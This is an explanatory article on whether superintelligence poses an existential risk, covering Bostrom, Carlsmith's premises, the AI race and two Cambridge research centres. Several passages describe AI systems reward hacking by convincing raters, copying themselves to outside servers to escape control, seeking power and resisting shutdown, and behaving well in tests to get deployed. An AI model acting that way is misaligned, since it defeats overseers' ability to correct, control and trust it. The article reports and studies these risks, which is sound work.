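# Whether Superintelligence Poses an Existential Risk: The Evidence and the Work of Two Cambridge Centres

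## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could drive humanity to extinction or permanently take away its control over its own future. For decades after the 1960s, the idea interested few people beyond some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers. It now concerns governments, the heads of AI companies and several university institutes, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Critics answer that the danger is speculative, or that discussing it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. The two sides disagree about the evidence, and they also often use the same words to mean different outcomes and different kinds of AI.

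### Extinction, loss of control and global catastrophe

Extinction means that every human dies. An AI system might, for example, make the Earth uninhabitable by altering its environment to serve the system's own goals, without regard for the people living there.

Permanent loss of human control differs from extinction because people may survive it. For example, AI systems might run the armies, factories and power stations, people might live at whatever standard those systems allowed, and no later generation could change the arrangement. A global catastrophe is serious harm to human well-being worldwide, which most people might survive. An example would be a pandemic that a small group engineered with AI's help and that killed several hundred million people.

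The usual test of which outcomes count as existential comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that could bring an early end to the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential". Bostrom graded risks by severity and scope, and an existential risk must rank at the top of both scales. It must kill people or ruin their lives for good, and do so across nearly all future generations. Extinction meets this test, but the engineered pandemic would meet it only if the survivors never rebuilt. Loss of control meets it when the loss is permanent and leaves humanity with a drastically poorer future than it could have had, so a benevolent AI guardian would be disputed.

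The literature treats the distinction between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe as very important. To explain why, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because killing everyone would also prevent all later human history. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, each for about a century, at least 10^16 people could live in the future. Reducing the risk of losing those lives by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth at least 10^8 lives in expectation.

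That sum rests on the contested ethical assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a future life counts as much as a present one. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that some theories of population ethics do not give the same verdict on extinction. People can reject the sum and still think that the deaths of everyone now alive would be worth preventing.

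Greaves also explains why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. Analysts worry just as much about an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, or a collapse that leaves the few survivors permanently at subsistence level. She partly sympathises with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for disasters that people survive, but keeps it for continuity. The broader definition is harder to apply because, while an observer could in principle check whether humanity was extinct, someone living just after an AI-enabled takeover could only predict whether it would be permanent.

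### Which machine, and which claim about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best people at virtually every intellectual task. A machine could be an AGI without being superintelligent, and most arguments about extinction concern superintelligence.

According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the term "AGI" has no agreed definition. Some commentators deny that anyone will ever build such a thing, while Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models already amount to a kind of it. Many of the definitions also come from companies selling the models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, treat AGI as a family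 of related concepts and show how much a forecast depends on which one is chosen. A large survey of AI researchers asked about two things that headlines would both call AGI. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, it was 2116.

Dates bear only on whether superintelligence is near. Whether it is possible and whether it would be dangerous are separate questions, and a person can accept any one of these claims while doubting another. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) asks separately whether people can build a superintelligent machine, whether they will, and whether a machine that came to dominate the world would be malevolent or benevolent. He answers that nobody knows for sure whether such a machine is possible, though most researchers think it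 is within reach.

Multiplying the probabilities of these claims gives the overall risk, so people who agree on much can still reach very different estimates. In an invented example, someone who gives a 90% chance that superintelligence is possible, a 50% chance that people build it this century if so, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe gets an overall risk of 4.5%. Someone who accepts the first two figures but raises the third to 60% gets 27%. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly is relevant to the second probability but doesn't change the third.

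### How deep learning produces behaviour

Whether a superintelligence would be dangerous depends a good deal on how developers build it. Today's leading method, deep learning, trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers until their outputs score well.

A neural network is a large collection of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a "weight", adds the results and passes on a simple function of the total. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the output.

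Training then needs a score. For a language model, the usual one measures how much probability the network gave to the word that really came next in a piece of text. After "The capital of France is", a network that gives "Paris" a probability p incurs an error of −ln(p): about 2.3 if p is 0.1, and about 0.1 if p is 0.9. An algorithm works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

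new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

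The resulting network can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers therefore train it further with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, which people rate or a program checks, for instance by running code the model wrote. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers that score well more likely. Companies often then connect the model to web browsers, memory and other software, making it an "agent" that can carry out tasks with little supervision.

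Developers choose the training examples and how to score and reward behaviour, then keep whatever behaviour does well, much as breeders select dogs for temperament. Programmers don't write the rules that produce a particular answer.

People who fear superintelligence point out that a score records what a system did, but not why. Two networks can do equally well in training and then behave differently in a situation that training never covered, and nobody can yet determine a large network's aims from its weights with confidence. People who doubt the danger accept these facts, but argue that if behaviour comes from selection, there is no obvious reason for a system to develop a wish to survive or dominate unless the data or the reward favours it, and developers control both. Developers can also test a model, find a fault and train it again. The two sides disagree about whether selecting for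 good conduct in the cases developers can check produces good conduct in the cases they cannot, including those in which the system is more capable than its examiners.

### Alignment, reward hacking and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is failing to do so. Bengio and colleagues describe a small example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, with the coin always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same rewards during training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

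Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, raters wanted correct answers but could only reward answers that seemed correct to them. Training on their ratings made a system better at convincing them that its answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Suppose a firm gives an agent access to its computing account for an overnight job, and by morning the agent has copied itself to outside servers. Deleting the original would not stop the copies. The firm has lost control of the agent, though the police or the server owners may still regain it. In the severe scenarios that Bengio and colleagues discuss, regaining control is extremely costly or impossible for anyone.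 They also recognise a passive form, in which institutions hand over so many decisions to AI systems that people could not in practice take them back, even though no system resists.

They list three requirements for the active form: the capabilities to defeat oversight, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives the system the access to do harm. Experts who disagree about the overall risk mostly disagree about one of these requirements. Misalignment affects only propensity, so a game-playing agent can be badly misaligned without being a threat to anyone.

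Alignment does not rule out an existential catastrophe either. A system may be aligned with the intentions of its user, its developer or society at large, and these can conflict. An AI aligned with a dictator's intentions could give him the permanent world regime on Greaves's list.

### From Good's machine to the 2023 statement

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on wartime code-breaking with Alan Turing, set out the argument about superintelligence in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement and still use Good's term for the result, an "intelligence explosion".

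*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by saying that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". It raises the danger only in a proviso, saying that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's guess that the machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" was a good one. He also predicted that it would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast that the page *I. J. Good* on the website Boys Who Cried AI treats as closed and fairly marks wrong. That error counts against his sense of timing but doesn't affect his reasoning about self-improvement.

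Bostrom made the proviso the main problem. *Existential Risks* (2002) separated "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or cope with, from "terminal" ones, and used the new term "existential risk" only for disasters that are both global and terminal. Cambridge founded CSER in 2012. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public. Its central argument is that high intelligence can serve almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis) and that machines with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation (instrumental convergence).

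On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said that Meta's leaders had not signed, and that the harms people already suffer from AI also need attention.

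According to its introduction, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was kept short to open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared their concern. The German broadcaster DW pointed out in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that the single sentence does not specify the risks, their severity, the remedy or who should apply it. It also gives no date or probability and does not use the word "superintelligence". The statement is good evidence that many leading researchers and executives were willing to put their names to the concern, but it does not settle whether they were right.

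### The kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on the question. Theoretical arguments can show whether a superintelligence with the wrong aims would have reason to escape control, given certain assumptions about how it would act. Measurements of progress help show how near superintelligence is by tracking how fast AI is improving, how general its abilities are, and whether it has begun to speed up its own development. Experiments and incidents can establish whether real systems trained by current methods pursue aims that nobody intended. Researchers use scenario studies to examine whether loss of control could plausibly lead to extinction, and at what points people could prevent it. Surveys and forecasts show how likely informed people think that outcome is and how widely their estimates differ.

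## How the two Cambridge centres frame the risk

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012 because they thought too few scholars were studying how technology could end humanity. The Leverhulme Centre grew out of CSER a few years later to study a wider range of questions about AI. Researchers at both centres take the danger from superintelligence seriously, but they usually study it alongside other risks and other kinds of AI, and they pay close attention to competition between developers.

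### The founders and their arguments

In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) describes sharing a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011 with Tallinn, one of the team behind the video-calling service Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as of heart disease or cancer. Price was about to take up a chair of philosophy at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society who was warning that technology might threaten human survival. Price introduced Tallinn to Rees.

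Tallinn worried about AI, while Rees wrote mostly about biotechnology. Price had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, but he saw no compelling grounds for confidence either. All three believed that the largest risks now come from people's own inventions. Price defined existential risks, roughly, as catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault". He thought asteroids and volcanoes were better understood and probably less dangerous.

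Price's argument about AI starts from the claim that human intelligence is a biological accident. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 1,000 calories a day, and nothing suggests that those limits produced the best possible mind. Yet humans dominate other species because of this level of intelligence, which has hardly changed for thousands of years. Technology is likely to let people get round the biological limits, either by altering their own minds or by building machines that can do what minds do. If that happens, Price argued, the most important constant in human history will start to change, in ways that are hard to predict.

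In 2013 the most disputed step was the claim that machines could match people at all. Price replied that engineers can study the brain, so they could in principle learn to reproduce what it does. He also challenged doubters to say where machines would have to stop. If someone thinks AI could reach the level of an early mammal but no further, for example, they need to explain what biology did next that no machine could do. Others objected that "intelligence" is too vague, and he answered that control over the environment is what matters. An automated furniture factory that took over the resources people live on would be dangerous even if it could not do philosophy.

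Events since then have favoured Price on the disputed step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Price's conclusion about danger is more modest. He claimed that we have no grounds for confidence, which is different from having grounds for fear, and he gave no probability. He borrowed Tallinn's comparison with a seat belt, which people sensibly wear even though accidents are rare. The comparison works well for cheap precautions, such as founding a research centre, but less well for expensive ones, such as halting AI development, because justifying those requires some idea of how likely an accident is.

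### A second centre with a wider remit

In December 2015 Cambridge announced a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust for a ten-year centre on the future of AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal at CSER, where he was then executive director. Price became the new centre's director, and Bostrom led its Oxford branch. The centre also had branches at Imperial College London and at Berkeley, the latter led by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) expected the money to create about ten postdoctoral posts and hoped it would let talented people make lasting careers in the field.

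He described the centre's remit as broader than CSER's "focus on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence". Its core concern would be the safe long-term development of AI, but it would also study nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. In the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, he explained that the new centre would build on CSER's work and put its concerns in a broader context, including different kinds of intelligence and the responsible development of technology. The founders also wanted to study the opportunities AI might bring, which a centre for existential risk would have little reason to do.

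The Leverhulme Centre's focus has since moved further from that of its parent, CSER. Both now belong to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The summary of the Leverhulme Centre's interests in the institute's *Our Research* includes algorithmic transparency, discrimination, consciousness, democracy and the natural environment, but not superintelligence. CSER's stated subject is still risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

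The centres' leaders in 2026 reflect these interests. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist and expert on nuclear security, became CSER's director in 2025. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists Rachel Adams as executive director of the Leverhulme Centre and Stephen Cave as its academic director. Adams founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which promotes fairer and more inclusive uses of AI. Cave also co-directs the Institute with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing.

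CSER's leadership has depended on short-term funding. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records a $1 million grant from the Institute, an American non-profit whose support allowed CSER to offer its next director a five-year post. The historian Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023 but soon left for a job at Columbia University. *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised a replacement post for one year initially, to allow time to make the case for a permanent one. The Templeton World Charity Foundation has also funded a CSER research project on managing extreme technological risk.

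Both centres also have ties to the AI industry. Tallinn, who helped to found CSER out of fear of AI, was an early investor in Anthropic, which builds frontier models. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* reports that Google DeepMind has hired Henry Shevlin, an associate director of the Leverhulme Centre, to work from May 2026 on subjects including machine consciousness and preparing for AGI. These ties are a reason to check whether the centres are too lenient with AI companies, though Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors have not been lenient about the race between developers.

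### AI in combination with other dangers

The two centres run a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, which Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. According to Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, its researchers try to identify which AI developments could have extreme or long-lasting effects, recommend ways to reduce the risks now, and help governments and companies act on the recommendations. They have advised British, European and United Nations bodies. Other researchers at the centres also devise tests of machine intelligence, classify catastrophes and run role-playing exercises about the future of AI.

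Much of this work concerns AI well short of superintelligence. Jess Whittlestone led a project for the two centres on how "intermediate" advances, meaning AI still below human level, might do extreme and lasting damage to society or bring it lasting benefits. CSER and its partners in technology companies and security institutes had already published a report in 2018 on how people could use AI maliciously. This approach is useful in practice because a government that doubts superintelligence will ever exist still has reason to care about AI that helps a terrorist design a pathogen. But it also makes the term "AI risk" less precise, and evidence that weaker AI can contribute to a catastrophe does not show that a superintelligence would escape control.

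Nuclear weapons provide the clearest example of a combined risk. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, published in May 2026, Amadae pointed out that leaders facing a possible attack may have only about 15 minutes to decide. They might then default to AI systems, some of which, she said, "tend to favour rapid escalation". Rendall and colleagues, who do not work at Cambridge, note that the Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to automate launch decisions. They think a weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might be tempted to do the same. However, several nuclear states have given assurances that people will stay in charge of launches, and AI might in some cases decide more rationally than a frightened leader. This danger does not require superintelligence, but the likely result is a nuclear war, which most people might survive.

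### What could kill everyone

Ó hÉigeartaigh addressed the narrower question of extinction in a 2025 review of research on its possible causes. He asked "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" and mostly left aside the ethics of extinction. Most of the disasters that people fear would not cause extinction. To do so, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments in which people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. It would also have to overcome humanity's ability to learn about the threat and respond.

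| Possible cause | Main evidence | Judgement on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards, such as asteroids and eruptions | Geological record, tracking of asteroids, survival of early humans | Extremely unlikely |
| Climate change | Temperature records and climate models | Direct risk appears very low, but few researchers have studied the worst cases |
| Nuclear war | Known arsenals, rival models of how smoke would cool the climate | Could kill billions, but unlikely to cause extinction directly |
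| Natural pandemics | Past epidemics | Very unlikely as the main cause |
| Engineered pathogens | Past weapons programmes, judgement about future biology | Estimates range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 this century |
| AI | Theoretical argument, expert judgement | Experts disagree sharply; one estimate is 1 in 10 this century |

The review describes three ways in which AI could cause a global catastrophe. First, people could use it to fight more destructive wars, or it could help a military crisis escalate. Second, it could speed up other sciences, such as biology, faster than people learn to understand and govern the results. Third, people could build an AGI that acts on its own and plans better than any human, and then lose control of it.

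Ó hÉigeartaigh links loss of control most directly to extinction, and his own standard helps explain why. When AI contributes to a war or a pandemic, it makes an existing hazard worse, but the usual obstacles to extinction remain. Bombs are not aimed at the last survivors on remote islands, and people can learn how a disease spreads and avoid it. A highly capable system with the wrong goals might evade human oversight that stood in its way, then make the Earth uninhabitable out of indifference to human survival. Such a system could reach everyone and defeat their response, unlike any other hazard in the review. This argument assumes that the system has such goals and the power to pursue them, and he notes that many leading researchers think the outcome highly unlikely.

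AI also differs from the other causes in the strength of the evidence. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that the chance of extinction from natural hazards is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is several hundred times higher, but it is his considered judgement and not a calculation from past cases. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to regard Ord's figures as partly guesswork, and Ord himself offered them only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. Critics have argued that his estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

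AI therefore ranks near the top of the list of risks by estimated probability, but there is less hard evidence for it than for most of the others, so its high ranking depends heavily on whose judgement one trusts. The shortage of evidence is not a reason to treat the risk as small, because humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years without superintelligent machines does not show whether it would survive them.

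The review also covers how disasters could combine. A world struggling to recover from a nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid, for instance, so Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that avoiding or handling lesser catastrophes would leave civilisation better able to face the worst ones. The argument is strong for most of the risks listed but weaker for superintelligence, because food stores and spare power stations would offer limited protection against an opponent that could plan around them. Stable governments that trust one another would probably help more, because they could agree to slow AI development.

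### The race as a hazard in itself

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied competition between AI developers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which won the best-paper prize at a new academic conference on AI ethics and society. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a study of ethical guidelines that draws on their work, the main worry is that either a race or talk of one makes safety precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely.

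Talk alone could do this because companies act on what they believe about their rivals. A company that believes a rival is a month behind and that second place is worthless would expect to lose if it ran a two-month safety test, even if the rival was really two years behind or not competing at all. Governments that believe in a race have a similar reason to relax their rules.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance through AI began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. Many of its promoters stand to gain from it, through investment or lighter regulation. He says there is a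 real race to AGI, but it is mostly between American companies.

He and three co-authors gathered evidence for this view in 2026, and one of them set out much of it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some of it concerns motives. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's later advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead.

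China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through ordinary industries. Its latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. A state project to build AGI would need to pool the country's computing power, and the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to do so. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its initial public offering, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

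These facts are not equally strong evidence. A claim can be true even if people profit from it, and the Transformer article accepts that some believers in the race are sincere. Published plans show only what a government is willing to announce. The lack of centralised computing is better evidence, because such an effort would be expensive and hard to hide. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI. The word "fiction" therefore goes further than the evidence, which supports the narrower claim that Beijing was not running a national race to superintelligence as of early 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh leads projects on AI governance with Chinese researchers, so he knows the subject unusually well and has some stake in the belief that cooperation can work.

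The best argument for racing is that if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest permanently, a large lead would be worth having even over a rival that had not started. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognise the importance of AGI, and that the survival of the free world depended on staying ahead. Ó hÉigeartaigh answers that this story could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". A country that hears its rival announce a race for dominance has good reason to join it.

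Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and also question what the winner would gain. They agree that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and they list three dangers for the United States if it races anyway: China could overtake it, the contest could start a war, or people could lose control of the resulting machines. The possibility of losing control most weakens Aschenbrenner's case, which assumes that the winner would control what it had built. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, coming first brings no lasting advantage, and haste makes failure more likely. People who think control will be fairly easy have much less reason to accept this, so the argument about the race depends largely on the argument about alignment.

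### Dissent from within

The sharpest criticism of the field has come partly from CSER itself. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, a CSER researcher, argued in *Democratising Risk* that existing methods for studying existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the danger.

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they think dominates the field. In the 2024 version of the paper, they say that this approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, and that this definition rests on three contested beliefs: utilitarianism, transhumanism and longtermism. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. Longtermists give great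 moral weight to the vast number of people who may live in the distant future. Bostrom's calculation about 10^16 future lives is a good example of the reasoning they criticise.

Cremer and Kemp argue that most people do not hold this set of beliefs, so it is a poor basis for a field that often speaks for humanity. They also call it undemocratic because it fits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk. They warn that if the whole future is at stake, almost any measure to prevent a catastrophe can seem justified, including a pre-emptive attack or authoritarian rule.

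Cremer and Kemp's objection about values can be partly answered. Price's essay relied on neither utilitarianism nor transhumanism, and ended by asking readers to think of the children in the back of the car. Ó hÉigeartaigh's review shows that a scholar can examine the causes of extinction without first deciding how much future lives are worth. But limiting the subject to extinction leaves out the permanent world tyranny that Greaves wanted the definition to cover. If the definition also includes ruined futures, someone has to decide which futures count as ruined, and that makes Cremer and Kemp's objection much harder to answer.

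Their warning about exceptional measures also looks stronger than it did in 2021. The Transformer article traces part of the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to advanced chips to people who feared AGI, one of whom had researched existential risk at Oxford. Several of them believed that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Export controls are far milder than a pre-emptive attack, and their supporters can reasonably argue that slowing the spread of advanced chips gives safety work more time. But concern about superintelligence helped produce a policy that Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors link to the race they fear.

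The field has published and discussed its critics' work. Cremer and Kemp's paper reappeared in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's review reports their objection that most people would not share Bostrom's idea of a desirable future. Acting on the criticism has proved harder. Cremer and Kemp wanted far more people to be involved in decisions about these risks, but CSER still depends on a small number of donors, and one of its founders has invested in a company building the technology he fears.

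## The theoretical argument that a superintelligence could escape human control

Ó hÉigeartaigh's review placed AI near the top of the possible causes of extinction mainly because of a theoretical argument. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so people who fear one have to reason from general claims about goals and power. They word the argument in many ways, but most versions rest on five premises:

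1. People can build AI systems far more capable than themselves, and probably will.
2. Those systems will pursue goals, making plans and carrying them out.
3. The goals may differ from what people want.
4. Most goals give a system reason to gain power and to resist shutdown.
5. In a conflict with people, a far more capable agent would prevail.

If all five premises are true, humanity could permanently lose control of its future. This is only a possibility, because the third premise is only that the goals may differ. The likelihood depends mostly on how often they differ and how strong an incentive they give a superintelligence to seize power.

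### Why a capable machine might have bad goals and seek power

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would not necessarily be wise enough to treat it well. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a machine programmed to lose at chess. As its intelligence rises, it gets better at losing, but it does not conclude that it should win, or give up chess and fight poverty, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "good".

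Carlsmith points out that the orthogonality thesis covers only what is possible in principle, and that high intelligence and decent goals might still tend to go together in practice. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell seems to expect this. In an interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she said she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The thesis cannot prove her wrong, because it implies only that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and expecting bad goals requires a separate argument.

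The risk of losing control comes mainly from the difficulty of telling a machine what people want. Swoboda and colleagues recall King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he could not eat. Deep learning adds another difficulty because developers reward behaviour without seeing the goal behind it, as in the earlier example of the coin.

Instrumental convergence supports the fourth premise. A system whose final goal is to find a cancer drug and one whose final goal is to raise a shipping company's profits would both do better with more money and computing power, and both would fail if somebody shut them down. Both therefore have reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown, even if they don't fear death or enjoy power. Each also has reason to protect its present goal, since a system with a new goal would stop working towards the old one.

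Goals that seem harmless can therefore bring agents into conflict. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but the two are probably at odds if each project might fail for lack of energy. Carlsmith thinks this kind of active opposition makes AI different from other dangerous technologies such as radioactive waste, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it.

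### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith set out his version as six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability. He was writing about systems that make plans using a model of the world, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. Such a system could fall short of superintelligence, because it needs to excel at only some tasks. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

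| Premise | Carlsmith's figures, 2021 | Higher figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 95% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
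| 5. The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 80% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 39% |

Carlsmith multiplied his figures to get about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051). In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He found the third premise the hardest to judge. Developers might remove most of the danger by training systems firmly against any power-seeking they can observe, and ordinary testing should reveal many faults before release. But a system might behave well in tests because it benefits from being deployed, or a company under pressure from rivals might release a system it has doubts about. He gave the fifth premise 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the defeat of the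 whole species. Smaller disasters might also lead governments to ban the systems responsible.

The higher figures in the table are invented to show how much the answer can change. No premise becomes certain, yet the result is more than seven times as large. Most of the increase comes from large changes to the third and fifth premises, which go from less likely than not to likely. The result is also sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures gives 12%, while subtracting ten points gives just under 2%. His own low and high figures gave answers from about 1% to about 40%. Nobody can judge premises like these to within ten points, so the calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the risk.

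### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Some readers thought Carlsmith's estimate was low because of his method. When he posted his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* online for discussion, one commenter objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. The commenter suspected a "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone breaks a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a low probability, whatever the claim.

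Splitting a prediction into steps can understate the risk for several reasons. Many people are reluctant to give any prediction a probability above about 80%. If they apply that limit to each step, a two-step argument can reach at most 64%, and a six-step argument at most 26%. People may also judge a later step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for instance, safeguards have already failed badly, and the chance of worse to come should be higher than it seems today. Finally, a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith accepted this last point and said his total was a lower bound, which he would probably raise by a percentage point or two.

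Estimating the probability of the whole claim at once also introduces bias. A forecaster in the same discussion said that people often overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war after a border clash, because they overlook how many further steps it would take. Breaking the question into steps corrects this. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't affect the result, because he deliberately kept the figures in the two versions consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps.

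Splitting a claim into parts therefore tends to lower the estimate, but for some people the lower estimate is more accurate. A sensible check is to compare estimates for long and short versions of the claim, ideally with different people estimating each.

### Disaster as the default outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like their current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this.

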